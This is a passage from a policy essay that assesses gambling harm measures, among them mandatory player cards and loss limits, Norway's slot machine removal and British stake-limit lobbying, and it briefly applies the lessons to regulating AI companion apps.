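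If this explanation is right, the card had reduced gambling mainly among occasional players who did not think a card was worth the trouble. Total losses would have fallen while the heaviest gamblers carried on much as before. But the corporation did not separate the effect of removing the card from the effect of the new terminals, and the minister's claim about people with addictions is hard to check without the underlying data.

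Victoria tested a similar design in 2025. In May, its parliament passed a law allowing the government to make player cards mandatory in hotels and clubs. The Victorian Government's *New Trial To Help Prevent Gambling Harm* (2025) announced a trial at all 43 gambling venues in Monash, Greater Dandenong and Ballarat from September to November. Customers had to use a YourPlay card but could decide whether to set a loss limit.

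The Alliance for Gambling Reform, a campaign group, withdrew its support and called the trial a "complete waste of time" without mandatory limits, according to the Dandenong Star Journal's *Gaming Minister defends ‘robust’ pokies trial* (2025). The minister replied that the government had always planned to proceed in phases, and told the Parliament of Victoria (2025) that the trial was always meant to be about carded play. Such a trial can test whether the equipment works and whether customers will accept a card, but not what mandatory limits would do. No evaluation appears to have been published by early December 2026.

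Finland has also required people to identify themselves on its gambling machines since 2021. Identification lets the state-owned operator enforce limits and turn away people who have excluded themselves. The requirement's effect is hard to separate from that of the long pandemic closures shortly before it.

### Limits that every player must set

The Crown Melbourne casino is the main Australian test of mandatory limits. In 2021, a royal commission, a formal public inquiry, judged the voluntary YourPlay system unsuccessful and recommended "a full, mandatory, binding, pre-commitment system" for the casino's machines. Since 14 December 2023, everyone who plays them has had to set time and loss limits. The Victorian Government's *Keeping Patrons Safe From Gambling Harm* (2023) explains that people who reach a limit cannot use any machine at the casino for 24 hours or seven days, depending on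 the period they chose.

The casino also has to link each card to a person's identity, which makes it harder to start again with a new one. A large venue can evidently operate a mandatory card, since more than 400,000 people registered in the first 12 months, according to Crown Resorts' *Crown Melbourne welcomes carded play throughout Victoria* (2024).

Enforcement was good but not perfect. The Riverine Herald reported that the regulator censured Crown because 22 people kept playing after reaching a limit and another 10 used a card on an account not in their legal name. These numbers are small next to 400,000 registrations, but most registered customers may never have reached a limit, so the failure rate among those who did could be considerably higher.

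Apparently no published study has examined whether people at Crown now lose less. A before-and-after comparison of the casino's revenue would not be enough, because someone who reached their limit could continue at a nearby hotel. YourPlay remained voluntary elsewhere when the casino's rule began, as the regulator, the VGCCC, had specified. A good study would follow the same people across all venues and look separately at those who had been losing the most. Victoria's central system could provide some of this data, but voluntary use would leave large gaps outside the casino.

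The Australian Capital Territory may become a broader test. A bill introduced in October 2026 would require every player to have a verified account and set a loss limit, and would ban cash machines in gambling venues (Tupikova, 2026, *ACT Bill Would Make Pokies Cashless and Ban ATMs at Venues*).

People may spend more when gambling moves from cash to accounts, because paying is easier. Tonkin (2025), in *Gambling Legislation Amendment (Pre-commitment and Carded Play) Bill 2024*, summarizes a warning about this from the Victorian Responsible Gambling Foundation, a public body. The foundation argued that handing over cash feels more painful than paying from an account, and that going to get more cash gives people a break. It still thought carded play could help if its design focused on preventing harm. A player with a $1 million account limit and instant bank transfers could end up worse off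 than one carrying $100 in cash.

### Ceilings imposed on everyone

In Norway, Norsk Tipping goes further and, since autumn 2016, has not let anyone lose more than NOK 20,000 (about €2,100 at the time) per month across all its games. It was unusually well placed to impose this limit because Norway had earlier banned privately operated slot machines and replaced them with terminals that require a player card. Only scratchcards bought in shops could be played without a card.

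Lower ceilings applied to riskier products, as Auer, Hopfgartner and Griffiths (2018), in *The effect of loss-limit reminders on gambling behavior*, explain.

| Norsk Tipping product | Maximum loss per day | Maximum loss per month |
|---|---|---|
| All games together | None stated | NOK 20,000 |
| Online casino, bingo and scratchcards | NOK 4,000 | NOK 10,000 |
| Video lottery terminals | NOK 2,700 | NOK 4,400 |

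People who used these riskier products also had to choose personal limits within the ceilings. They could lower their overall monthly limit immediately, but an increase took effect only on the first day of the next month. This delay is a sensible protection because someone who has just lost a lot of money cannot raise the limit that night to try to win it back.

A person who reached the overall ceiling every month would lose NOK 240,000 a year, more than many households could afford. The ceiling on video lottery terminals allows losses of NOK 52,800 a year, so it protects people who play only those machines much better. A high ceiling can help the few people who would otherwise lose far more, but it doesn't protect people who would be ruined by losing a tenth of what it allows.

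An older study of online sports bettors, summarized by Auer and colleagues, shows that a high deposit limit affects few people. The betting company capped deposits at €1,000 a day and €5,000 a month. Over two years, only 0.3% of 47,000 customers tried to exceed their deposit limit, and 95% never deposited more than €1,050 in a month.

In a survey of 2,352 Norsk Tipping customers, a majority found the new ceiling useful and helpful. About two thirds of high-risk gamblers were positive about such limits, while the rest viewed them less favourably, perhaps because the limits got in their way. An earlier study had found strong opposition to mandatory limits among gamblers in Canada, so acceptance may depend on how familiar people are with player cards. The survey measured only opinions, so it cannot show whether anyone lost less money.

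Auer and colleagues came closer to measuring behaviour when they studied a message that Norsk Tipping sends to people who have lost 80% of their personal monthly limit. They identified 7,884 people who received at least one of these messages in early 2017, and tried to match each with similar people who had received none, using age, sex, types of game, amount bet and expected losses. In 64% of the matched cases, the person who received the message had the more favourable change in expected losses a few months later. We would expect about 50% if the messages made no difference.

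This difference may not be due to the message. People with the same expected losses who never reached 80% of their limit had probably set a higher limit or been luckier. Recipients may therefore have gambled less later because their limits were lower, they were more cautious to begin with, or they had just lost more than usual. A trial that randomly withheld the message from some people would separate its effect from these other explanations.

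The results for heavier gamblers are less encouraging. Auer and colleagues divided the matched players into ten groups by how much they had lost. In the group with the highest losses, the message made no significant difference, and 38% of players raised their limit at least once in three months, compared with 15% in the group with the lowest losses. The analysis excluded most of the very heaviest gamblers because the researchers could not find similar players to match them with. The 40% without a match had bet about NOK 82,000 on average, nearly 14 times as much as those in the analysis.

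No Australian state has yet tried an imposed ceiling. Tasmania planned a card that would have capped losses at $100 a day or $5,000 a year, well below Norway's overall ceiling. According to SoloAzar's *Tasmania introduces new gambling harm measures as cashless card reform is abandoned*, the government dropped the card in late 2024 after strong opposition from the hospitality sector. Its replacement is a cashless ticket that holds up to $200 at a time, with no daily limit. Webb's (2026) motion in the state's upper house, *Deloitte Access Economics Report*, cites consultants' modelling, which forecast that the original card would have generated greater economic activity.

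### Why the heaviest gamblers are hard to reach

To set a voluntary limit, people have to see before they start playing that they have a problem or might get one, and many do not. In New South Wales, customers thought limits were for other people with gambling problems. Staff in Victoria said that customers at risk did not want to know how much they were spending, while customers not at risk assumed the scheme was not for them. Both groups worried that using the card would mark them out as having a problem.

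Some people with gambling problems do use these tools. In a survey of 5,878 Norwegian gamblers, Engebø and colleagues found that moderate-risk and problem gamblers were more likely than others to have used each of the eight measures they asked about. Some people evidently turn to limits because they have a problem. But only 23% of all gamblers had ever set a loss limit they could afford, even though some games in Norway require a limit. The survey cannot show whether the limits worked, because it recorded only whether people had ever used them.

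There is some evidence that limits help heavy gamblers who choose them. Auer and colleagues describe an Austrian study in which the heaviest online gamblers who set limits reduced their play more than similar gamblers who did not. But people who set a limit may already have decided to cut down, so the limit could help them without having the same effect on someone forced to set one.

Mandatory limits apply to everyone, but they can still fail in three ways. A player can set a limit so high that they never reach it, as many casino customers did with YourPlay. A player can also raise a limit after reaching it, which a waiting period delays but does not prevent. Customers in New South Wales who had set limits in other kinds of gambling said they had often changed or removed a limit after reaching it. Finally, a player can use someone else's card or a second card of their own.

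Each weakness has a partial remedy that makes the system more restrictive. An imposed ceiling stops players from setting absurdly high limits, a longer delay makes limits harder to raise, and identity checks make it harder to use several cards. A system with all three remedies looks a lot like Norway's, which is the kind that privacy advocates have most reason to question.

### The case against registered play

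Cash lets an adult play a legal game without telling anyone. A mandatory card records where a named person played, when, how much they lost and whether they ignored a warning. Anyone who reads a few months of these records can make a good guess about whether the person is addicted. Lenders, employers, insurers, divorce lawyers and thieves could all use that information. Most people in the database would have done nothing to justify this tracking. In the Norwegian survey, 93% of gamblers scored below the threshold for moderate risk.

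Promises to use the data only to reduce harm are hard to rely on, because the cards usually have a second purpose. Victoria's government also wants carded play to deter money laundering, and that requires records investigators can trace to a person. Tonkin notes that the Victorian bill left rules on the collection, storage, use and disclosure of card data to later regulations, so the government is asking people to accept the tracking before they know what protects them. A future government could also loosen regulations more easily than an act of parliament.

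These fears are reasonable for people who have seen the government use a database against them. Staff in Victorian venues told Whetton and colleagues that customers thought "track your play" meant the government would track them, and worried about their taxes and welfare payments. Some mentioned robodebt, an Australian government scheme that used automated calculations to demand money from welfare recipients, often wrongly.

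Privacy fears could also defeat the purpose of the card. In the New South Wales research, frequent gamblers who didn't use the card said they would probably stop using the machines if they had to register. Giving up gambling might be good for them, but any who moved to an unlicensed website would lose whatever protection the venue offered. The researchers interviewed only 15 of these non-users, who were predicting their own behaviour, so nobody knows how common either response would be.

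Governments have offered several privacy safeguards. Victoria's casual cards do not require identification, and staff could have promoted them more to people worried about privacy. But a person who can pick up a new anonymous card can always escape a limit, so these cards are incompatible with binding limits. In New South Wales, the panel and the regulator received only anonymized data from the trial, according to the NSW Government's *How research was conducted*. This is good practice for research, but a working system still has to recognize each player.

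The New South Wales panel also proposed letting people deposit limited amounts of cash into registered accounts, according to AAP's *Pokies panel pushes to keep cash for gamblers*. Cash deposits would keep gambling off some people's bank statements, but the gambling system would still record it.

A better safeguard would be to store less data. A monthly loss limit needs only one account per person and a running total, not a permanent list of every session. An independent body could check identities and give each person a single code. The gambling system would store the code and the total, and delete the details of each session after a short period for resolving disputes. A leak could then reveal much less, but investigators who want a full trail of transactions would not be satisfied. A government would have to choose between protecting privacy and helping investigators, or keep separate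 records with stricter rules for access.

Many regular players already give up this information through loyalty schemes that reward them for gambling. Engebø and colleagues cite Australian studies in which people who used loyalty cards were more likely to be at risk. A well-regulated limit might add little to the tracking of these players. This argument does not apply to people who have deliberately avoided loyalty schemes, and they have the strongest objection to a mandatory card.

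### How the designs fare on the democratic test

None of the four designs favors a particular viewpoint, and Nova Scotia showed that a government can reverse even a mandatory system within a few years. The designs differ much more in the burden they place on users and the data they collect.

A voluntary card passes easily because anyone who dislikes it can ignore it. But too many people ignore it for it to be a government's main protection against gambling harm.

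A mandatory card with an optional limit is the hardest to justify. It collects data on everyone but protects only the people who choose to set a limit, and a voluntary card with a prompt at registration might protect them about as well. The mandatory card therefore fails the test as a harm-reduction measure, on both data and the burden on users. A government could still defend it as a measure against money laundering, but it should say so openly and show that less intrusive checks, such as identification for large payouts, would not be enough.

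The case for mandatory limits and imposed ceilings is stronger than the case for voluntary cards or stake limits. Voluntary cards protect far fewer people, and stake limits do not stop losses from accumulating over a month. When a player reaches a mandatory limit or ceiling, the supplier also has to refuse the next bet. A democratic version would need a legal basis that people can challenge in court, and strict data rules written into the law itself. Norsk Tipping, a state-owned company, introduced its own ceiling, so an act of parliament setting out the ceiling and the data rules would be a clearer model for other countries.

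It is still uncertain whether the benefits justify the burden. There is no good evidence yet that either design reduces harm, mainly because nobody has published a suitable study. An imposed ceiling has the stronger case in principle, because it does not rely on players to choose a sensible limit. A democracy could reasonably try one for a fixed period, provided it publishes the results for the heaviest losers and deletes the data if the scheme ends.

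### Limits on time spent with AI

A company that runs an AI companion or a feed usually requires an account and can already measure how long each person uses the product. It could therefore offer and enforce a daily time limit without collecting new data or reading conversations. The Åland trial suggests that the company should ask about a limit when people sign up. An option hidden in the settings would probably attract few users. The heaviest users might well raise their limits, as many of the heaviest gamblers in the Norwegian study did.

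A limit that applied across several companies' products would be much more intrusive. It would need a central system to recognize the same person on each service, as YourPlay does across venues. Even if the system stored only minutes of use, it could reveal that a person used a romantic companion every night. It would also need identity checks to stop people from opening second accounts, which raises some of the same problems as age checks for AI. Gambling limits prevent a measurable financial loss. A government would need much better evidence about the harm from time spent with AI to justify such a system for adults.

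## Norway's removal of slot machines

In mid-2007, Norway removed every slot machine from its shops, kiosks and bus stations, whereas design rules, stake limits and player cards leave machines in place. About a year and a half later, a smaller number of tamer machines replaced the ones Norway had removed. Ingeborg Rossow, a researcher at the Norwegian Institute of Public Health, knew of only four studied examples of places making gambling less available, according to Wikström (2017), in *Increased accessibility leads to greater harm*.

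### From private machines to a state monopoly

Norway had about 19,000 slot machines in 2001, and over 100 private companies ran them, according to Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen (2021), in *Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation*. A company usually worked with a charity and shared the income with it. The Supreme Court judgment that settled the dispute over these machines, Norges Høyesterett's *HR-2007-01144-A* (2007), reports that stakes on them rose from NOK 0.2 billion in 1990 to NOK 27.1 billion in 2005. By 2005 people were staking more than twice as much on them as on horse racing and all the games of the state-owned Norsk Tipping combined.

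A law of August 2003 gave Norsk Tipping a monopoly on machines that pay out money. The government wanted to reduce gambling addiction and crime and to enforce the age limit of 18 more strictly. Charities would receive part of Norsk Tipping's surplus to replace their machine income. Private machines were due to disappear by January 2006, but the industry's trade association had sued eleven days before the bill became law. It argued that the monopoly broke the European Economic Area agreement, which extends EU rules on free trade in services to Norway.

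| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2004 | Oslo District Court rules for the industry |
| December 2004 | Norsk Tipping stops installing its own machines |
| August 2005 | An appeal court rules for the state |
| July 2006 | Norway bans banknote acceptors, so machines take only coins |
| 14 March 2007 | The EFTA Court, which interprets the agreement for Norway, rules for the state |
| 26 June 2007 | The Supreme Court rules for the state |
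| End of June 2007 | Private operators have to remove their machines |
| Mainly from 2009 | Norsk Tipping introduces its own terminals, called Multix |

There were about a fifth as many Multix terminals as old machines. The terminals worked only with a player card, which made loss limits enforceable. They also had less stimulating sound and light, and did not pay winnings in cash.

### Teenagers and the banknote ban

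The banknote ban is easier to evaluate than most gambling rules because researchers had surveyed teenagers twice before it. Hansen and Rossow (2010), in *Limited Cash Flow on Slot Machines*, compared school surveys from 2004, 2005 and 2006, each with about 20,000 pupils aged 13 to 19. They found no significant change between 2004 and 2005. After the ban, pupils played slot machines 20% less often, the share who played them frequently fell by 26%, and the share with gambling problems fell by 20%.

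The figures were flat before the ban, so the fall that followed is unlikely to have been under way already. The school surveys also had high response rates, between 77% and 92% (Hansen 2012, *Spilleforbud gir alle gevinst*). But the ban covered the whole country at once, so there was no comparison group, and the public debate about slot machines may itself have discouraged some teenagers from playing. Many of these pupils were too young to play legally, so removing the banknote slot seems to have reduced gambling that the age limit had failed to prevent.

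*Gambling and gambling regulation in Norway* (Rossow, 2014) found no change in adult problem gambling after the banknote ban, although fewer people called the national gambling helpline. For teenagers, the later removal of the machines had less clear results than the banknote ban. *Game over?*, a thesis based on the school surveys, found that teenagers gambled less after both measures, but problem gambling did not follow the same pattern. It suggests that other changes in the gambling market were partly responsible.

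### Adults before and after the removal

Lund's *Gambling Behaviour and the Prevalence of Gambling Problems in Adult EGM Gamblers* (2009) is the most direct study of the removal because it surveyed the same 1,293 adult machine players once before and once after July 2007. Afterwards they gambled less often and had fewer gambling problems, and even the most active players cut back. The study found no sign of an illegal machine market or of a switch to other games. Other gambling also fell, perhaps because playing one game had encouraged people to play others.

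This is encouraging, but the panel had no comparison group either. People who gamble heavily at the time of one survey tend to gamble less by the next, even without a change in policy. Both surveys took place in 2007, so the second came at most six months after the removal, which may have been too early to detect a move to online gambling.

A 2009 follow-up by the research institute SINTEF, *Changes in Norwegian Gambling Habits and the Influence of the Ban*, had more mixed results. It found that about half of slot machine players had stopped gambling or cut down significantly, while the other half gambled as much as before or more. This is a rough estimate, because it comes from telephone interviews with only 48 people, 29 of whom said they had a gambling problem.

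It is also unclear how much problem gambling fell among adults in general. SINTEF surveyed the population before and after the removal and found no significant change in the share of people with a gambling problem. Rossow drew on the same surveys and others and concluded that adult problem gambling fell, but warned that response rates had dropped a lot and that such low percentages can easily change by chance.

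### Where the players and the money went

Engebø and colleagues studied a much longer period, combining telephone surveys conducted from 2005 to 2018 with 28,251 people aged 15 and over. They used a statistical model to estimate what share had taken part in each kind of gambling in the previous year.

| Kind of gambling | 2005–2007 | 2008–2013 | 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 82.1% | 76.3% | 72.7% |
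| Slot machines, later Multix | 18.7% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Games in bingo halls | 1.7% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Foreign websites | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| Online casino, bingo and scratch games | 0.7% | 1.6% | 5.6% |

The fall in machine play is unsurprising, since there were no machines outside bingo halls for the first part of 2008–2013. But play stayed low even after Multix arrived, when a fifth as many machines as before the removal attracted about a twelfth as many players.

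The industry had predicted that players would move to foreign gambling websites, but participation in these rose by only 0.6 percentage points between the first two periods. Even if every additional user was a former slot machine player, that is about one for every 29 people who stopped playing the machines. However, the surveys did not measure how much money people gambled. If the few who moved were among the heaviest gamblers, their losses could have been large, and foreign sites did not have Norsk Tipping's loss limits.

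Revenue gives a second estimate of displacement. Players' recorded losses on all gambling fell from NOK 11.7 billion in 2005 to NOK 7.9 billion in 2008. Slot machines accounted for 45% of the 2005 figure, or about NOK 5.3 billion, so losses on other gambling must have grown by about NOK 1.5 billion. At most, about 28% of the lost machine revenue moved to other recorded gambling, and some of that growth would have happened anyway. After Britain's stake cut, as much as three quarters of the lost revenue may have moved. The difference is plausible because British players could switch to slots on the same terminal, but the Norwegian figures may miss money that people lost abroad.

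Calls to the helpline fell from 2,100 in 2005 to 657 in 2008, a drop of 69%. Slot machines had been the main problem callers reported, so the drop is good evidence that fewer people were in trouble with them. Calls may also have fallen partly because the helpline was no longer new.

People with other gambling problems soon took the place of slot machine players in treatment. *After the Ban of Slot Machines in Norway* (2013) compared 99 patients at a Bergen clinic, some from before the removal and some from after it. The later patients were younger, more often employed and married, and mostly gambled online or on sports. They also had larger debts and more suicidal thoughts. Patient numbers fell shortly after the removal but then recovered, according to Science Norway's *Online betting reawakens old gambling problems*. This does not necessarily mean that slot machine players switched to other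 gambling, because the later patients had a different profile and online gambling was growing anyway.

The telephone surveys have serious weaknesses. Only 10% of the people selected for the June 2010 survey took part, and only 4% took part in an identical survey in 2020. Engebø and colleagues point out that trends can still be accurate if people's reasons for not answering stay the same. This is a strong assumption for a 13-year period in which the share of respondents on mobile phones rose from 29% to 94%.

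The study did not have a comparison country either. Gambling participation fell in Sweden and Denmark but rose in Finland and Iceland over roughly the same years, so the other Nordic countries do not show what would have happened in Norway without the reform. Engebø also works for Norway's gambling regulator. These facts weaken the evidence about the smaller changes in the table, but they do not cast doubt on the collapse in machine play.

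The improvement did not last either. The share of Norwegians scoring 3 or more on the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI) fell from 5.5% in 2005 to 3.6% in 2008 and 3.0% in 2013, but had risen to 4.5% by 2019. The surveys used different methods, so these figures are only roughly comparable. Serious problems have since become rarer, after stricter payment controls and a ban on advertising by foreign gambling companies, according to Science Norway's *Foreign gaming companies were banned from advertising*.

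### The total consumption model

The Norwegian reform is also a test of the total consumption model, a general theory of gambling harm that comes from research on alcohol. Countries where people drink more on average also have more heavy drinkers. The basic version of the model predicts that the more a population gambles in total, the more people will gamble excessively. An extended version also predicts more harm.

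The idea is that light and heavy gamblers respond to the same things, such as how easy it is to find a machine and whether their friends play. If everyone's monthly losses fell by 20%, people who had been losing between NOK 5,000 and NOK 6,250 would lose less than NOK 5,000. Fewer people would then be above that threshold, even though no policy targeted heavy gamblers.

*The total consumption model applied to gambling* (Rossow, 2018) found 12 relevant studies, 11 of which supported the model. But part of this support could be arithmetic. In a Finnish study summarized in *Gambling consumption and harm* (Kesaite, Wardle and Rossow, 2023), 4.2% of gamblers accounted for half of all spending. If those gamblers halved their spending and no one else changed theirs, the total would fall by a quarter. Total gambling and heavy gambling would then fall together, as the model predicts, but the model's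 explanation would not apply.

A better test is whether light and moderate gamblers change their behavior too. Hansen found that among Norwegian teenagers, light, moderate and heavy players all gambled less after the reforms. Rossow knew of no other study that had addressed this, and the 2023 review found no new primary studies of the model. Rossow also notes an exception for systems that cap consumption, such as Sweden's former alcohol rationing, where the average can change without much change among the heaviest consumers. Norsk Tipping's loss limits could have a similar effect.

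Helpline calls fell about twice as fast as revenue, which Engebø and colleagues see as support for the model. A simpler explanation is that slot machines were unusually harmful and Norway removed them. Later figures also suggest that the type of gambling matters. Problem gambling rose between 2015 and 2019, although fewer Norwegians were gambling than a decade earlier, and more of those who gambled did so online. The Norwegian data therefore fit the model loosely at best, and are better evidence for removing a dangerous product than for reducing gambling of every kind.

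### Whether the reform was democratic

The removal of the machines easily passes most of the working test. An elected parliament passed the law and could repeal it. Companies challenged it in court, and the state lost the first round. The removal also restricts the supplier, favors no opinion and requires no data about players. It is less clear whether a lighter measure would have protected people about as well. The banknote ban was lighter and had some success, but it was in force alone for only a year, so its longer-term effect on its own is unknown.

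The courts concentrated on the monopoly. The EFTA Court asked whether the monopoly would lead to "a more effective achievement of the aims" than less restrictive measures. TILEC's *EFTA and Gambling* (2007), a legal commentary, objected that courts normally ask whether a less restrictive measure would be equally effective. It argued that the new wording gave too little weight to how restrictive each option was.

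The EFTA Court thought it "reasonable to assume" that a well-supervised monopoly would fight addiction better than commercial companies or charities that relied on machine income. Norway's Supreme Court acknowledged that this was a general assumption and not a detailed assessment of Norway, where the new system had not yet started. It still upheld the law, partly because it thought judges should be cautious about overruling such political decisions. It gave little weight to research cited by the industry that found monopolies no better than licensed companies at reducing problem gambling.

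The rulings therefore established that the monopoly was legal, but not that it was necessary. The studies cannot show that it was necessary either, because they mainly measured the effects of banning banknotes and removing machines. Norway could have licensed private companies to run a small number of card-only terminals under the same loss limits, and nobody knows whether that would have worked as well. When Norsk Tipping introduced its terminals, adult gambling problems and helpline calls increased again, though not to their earlier levels.

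Critics also objected that the state would profit from the gambling it was supposed to restrain. The Progress Party, which opposed the monopoly in parliament, warned that a minister would control gambling while the state had a commercial interest in it. The EFTA Court held that raising money for good causes could not justify the monopoly, but accepted that limiting lost revenue was only a secondary aim.

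This conflict of interest is real. By 2011 Norsk Tipping's revenue had grown by nearly 70% in five years, and it was spending over €40 million a year on advertising and other promotion, according to Science Norway's article on online betting. But the private system had a similar conflict, because charities depended on the machines for income. An independent regulator can also limit the damage. In 2026, for example, Norway's regulator ordered the state-owned Norsk Tipping to fix its faulty play breaks.

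Revenue may also explain why the reform happened. Rossow and Hansen (2016), in *Gambling and gambling policy in Norway*, suggest that compensation for lost income and media coverage of gambling problems helped make it politically feasible. Jensen, in *Money over misery*, compares Norway with more liberal Denmark and concludes that politicians put reducing addiction first only when the state does not benefit directly from gambling. Norway's earlier reforms had happened to cut the state off from machine revenue. If Jensen is right, the monopoly could make the next restriction harder to pass, because the state would now lose income.

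The removal therefore passes the test. The monopoly probably does too, but the case for it is weaker and depends on keeping the regulator independent of the people who spend Norsk Tipping's surplus.

### Removing AI companions from everyday places

Norway's machines stood where people went to buy groceries or catch a bus, so once they were removed, people no longer came across them by chance. A government could not do the same to an AI companion on someone's phone. If it banned domestic companions, users could probably find a foreign one in minutes. That few gamblers in Norway switched to other forms of gambling is therefore a poor guide to how users would respond to such a ban.

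A closer equivalent would be to remove AI companions from apps that people open for other reasons. A rule could require companies such as Meta, which puts AI characters in its messaging apps, to move companions to a separate app that people have to seek out. This would restrict the supplier, require no new data and leave adults free to use the product, but it might mainly reduce casual use. Whether that would also reduce harm depends on whether something like the total consumption model holds for AI companions, which researchers do not appear to have tested.

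## Lobbying, delay and weakened reforms

Norway's machine owners fought the state mainly in court. In Britain and Australia, the industry mainly tried to persuade politicians and voters. It often protected its income without defeating a reform outright, helped by postponed start dates and by compulsory limits being made optional.

### The bookmakers' forecasts

British bookmakers' main argument against a £2 stake limit on FOBTs was that it would close shops and destroy jobs. Their trade body, the Association of British Bookmakers (ABB), told the government in 2013 that a lower limit would put up to 7,900 shops at risk, according to SBC News' *ABB hits back at ‘misleading’ accusations* (2014). That was most of the betting shops in the country. NERA, an economics consultancy working for the campaign to cut the stake, expected only 700 to 1,200 closures and thought the remaining shops would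 gain business.

The most influential forecast came from the accountancy firm KPMG, which the ABB paid to study a £2 limit. Published accounts disagree about what its best-known figure, 4,500, meant. Zarb-Cousin wrote in 2020 that KPMG had expected the number of shops to fall to as few as 4,500. But Zarb-Cousin's *Bookies’ warnings to government exposed as false* gave 4,500 as the number of shops at risk. Riddle's *FOBT* quotes the ABB's own prediction that over 4,000 shops would close and 21,000 people would lose their jobs. The 4,500 were therefore shops that might be lost. The two readings are easy to confuse because 4,500 was about half of all betting shops.

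"At risk" also meant less than it seemed to. KPMG's full report stayed private until someone leaked it to The Times in November 2018, according to PoliticsHome's *more evidence why government should stop*. That month the Labour MP Clive Lewis told the House of Commons that the category included shops that would still make up to £20,000 a year in profit, and that KPMG expected these shops to become less profitable, not to close, according to Hansard's *Finance (No. 3) Bill Debate* (2018). Lewis was a critic of the industry, but if his summary is accurate, the ABB's public prediction went well beyond the study it had paid for.

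The Gambling Commission has counted betting shops regularly since the cut.

| Date | Betting shops | Fall since March 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | 8,320 | – |
| September 2019 | 7,315 | 1,005 |
| March 2020 | 7,681 | 639 |
| 2022 | 6,219 | 2,101 |
| Year to March 2025 | 5,825 | 2,495 |
| April to June 2026 | 5,510 | 2,810 |

The apparent rise in early 2020 is more likely due to how shops were reported than to new openings. After seven years, the total fall is only 62% of KPMG's figure, and the cut did not cause all of it. The forecast by the campaign's consultants was about right for the first year, but it was too low if the cut caused even half of the closures since then. Velvet Glove, Iron Fist (2022) made a similar complaint about Zarb-Cousin, who had predicted a few hundred closures.

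The jobs forecast was less accurate, at least at first. Zarb-Cousin reported that bookmakers employed about 4,000 fewer people, partly because they had begun running shops with one member of staff. Employment across the gambling industry fell by 4.4%, or about 4,500 jobs, between March and September 2019, according to the Gambling Commission. Both figures are about a fifth of the 21,000 job losses the ABB predicted. The later closures must have led to more job losses, which these figures do not include.

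The KPMG study mattered because the government had little other evidence. DCMS's *Government response to the consultation on proposals for changes to Gaming Machines* (2018), the ministry's impact assessment, used it to estimate how many players would accept a lower stake and how many would give up gambling. Other consultants argued that more players would switch to other products, so the ministry adjusted its assumption about how many would accept the lower stake. It then estimated that the cut would cost businesses £540 million a year, but still recommended it.

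The industry has since made similar forecasts. In a dispute over gambling taxes, it warned of up to 40,000 lost jobs, and the bookmaker Betfred said a large rise would close all 1,300 of its shops, according to STV News' *Industry warns proposed gambling tax rises would cost up to 40,000 jobs*. These warnings could be right, since a tax rise is a different policy, but a government should insist on publishing the calculations behind them. Doing so for the earlier forecast would have exposed the problem with "at risk" much sooner.

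### Freedom, voluntary tools and paid research

The bookmakers' defenders had better arguments than their forecasts of shop closures. The Institute of Economic Affairs (2016), a free-market think tank, argued that it made little sense to crack down on machines in licensed, adults-only shops when people could place unlimited bets on their phones. This was a good argument for treating shops and phones consistently, but it also supported limiting online stakes, as Britain did in 2025.

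Critics accused bookmakers of targeting poor areas. *Masked Morality, a new theory variant* (Donoughue, 2024), a doctoral thesis by a consultant to the gambling industry, argues that betting shops open on busy high streets near their customers, who are mostly working class. Some of the hostility to the shops may have been distaste for those customers. Politicians should take this possibility seriously, because it is easy for them to restrict a pastime their friends don't enjoy. But it does not rebut the evidence of sudden large losses.

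Bookmakers also offered voluntary measures. PoliticsHome's *bookmakers welcome review of responsible gambling progress* lists limits players could set for themselves, a national scheme for people to exclude themselves from shops, and an end to advertising the machines. DCMS was not convinced that these had worked as well as hoped.

The one voluntary measure that might have changed the outcome was a lower maximum stake. Donoughue, who ran the secretariat of a group of MPs friendly to the industry, recalls that people at its meetings repeatedly suggested this to the ABB, which always refused. Nobody kept records of these meetings, so this account depends on Donoughue's memory. If it is true, the refusal was probably a mistake. The Gambling Commission had advised a limit of £30 or less for roulette, and a voluntary cut to that level would have made a £2 law harder to justify. The £2 limit was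 consistent with the Commission's advice, which left the exact figure to ministers, although some of the trade press said that ministers had rejected it.

The ABB maintained that nobody had shown the machines caused problem gambling. According to Donoughue, it had plenty of money but never commissioned research to test the point, so its opponents supplied the research instead. The arcades' trade body, Bacta, paid for a study that recommended a £10 limit. Arcades compete with betting shops for machine players, and Bacta welcomed the even lower limit the government chose.

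Gambling companies also funded much of Britain's wider research on gambling harm through voluntary donations. In 2020 a group of academics called for independent funding. Donoughue objects that critics have never identified a study that industry money distorted. This is a reasonable challenge, but funders can also shape a field by choosing which questions to fund. Britain replaced the donations with a compulsory levy in 2025.

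The campaign for the cut had a wealthy funder of its own. Derek Webb invented the casino game Three Card Poker and sold his casino games company for £17 million in 2012. By late 2017, according to press reports that Donoughue cites, he had spent £3 million on the Campaign for Fairer Gambling and given over half a million pounds to Labour and the Liberal Democrats. In *Commercial campaign against betting shops misleading parliamentarians*, the Association of British Bookmakers accused commercial rivals of being behind the campaign. It also noted that the parliamentary standards commissioner had found four breaches of the rules by the group of MPs investigating FOBTs. Webb had sold his company by the time the campaign became prominent, so a lower stake may not have made him any richer.

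The campaign exaggerated too. It said a player could lose £18,000 in an hour, which would require losing 180 consecutive spins at £100 each, while the expected loss on those spins was £486. The campaign also reported that people in the Birmingham Ladywood constituency gambled £163 million a year on the machines, a figure that counts the same money each time a player bets it again. Using national averages, Donoughue estimates that they lost about £7 million.

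### A resignation and a revolt

After the government announced the £2 limit in May 2018, the dispute was mainly about when it would start. KPMG had estimated that the limit would cost the Treasury £1.1 billion over three years, according to SBC News' *Online taxes to rise as FOBT stakes slashed to £2 despite evidence*. Ministers planned to make up the lost revenue by raising the tax on online casino games. In the Budget that October, the chancellor, Philip Hammond, set the start date as October 2019.

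Tracey Crouch, the minister who had launched the review of the machines, wanted the cut to begin in April and resigned in protest at the six-month delay. The Irish Times' *UK sports minister resigns over delay in new gambling laws* put the value of the delay to bookmakers at £900 million. That is about half a year of all their machine revenue, including revenue from slots that the new limit would not affect. Betting-shop machine revenue fell by £752 million in the first full year after the cut, so a better estimate is about £375 million, which is still a large reward for six months of lobbying.

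Several former ministers from the governing party, including Boris Johnson and Iain Duncan Smith, then joined opposition MPs in proposing amendments to bring the date forward, according to the BBC's *Gambling machine climbdown means new rules go ahead in April*. The Independent's *Theresa May forced into embarrassing climbdown on fixed-odds betting terminals* reports that more than 70 MPs backed the change. The government gave way about two weeks after the resignation and moved both the stake cut and the tax rise to April 2019.

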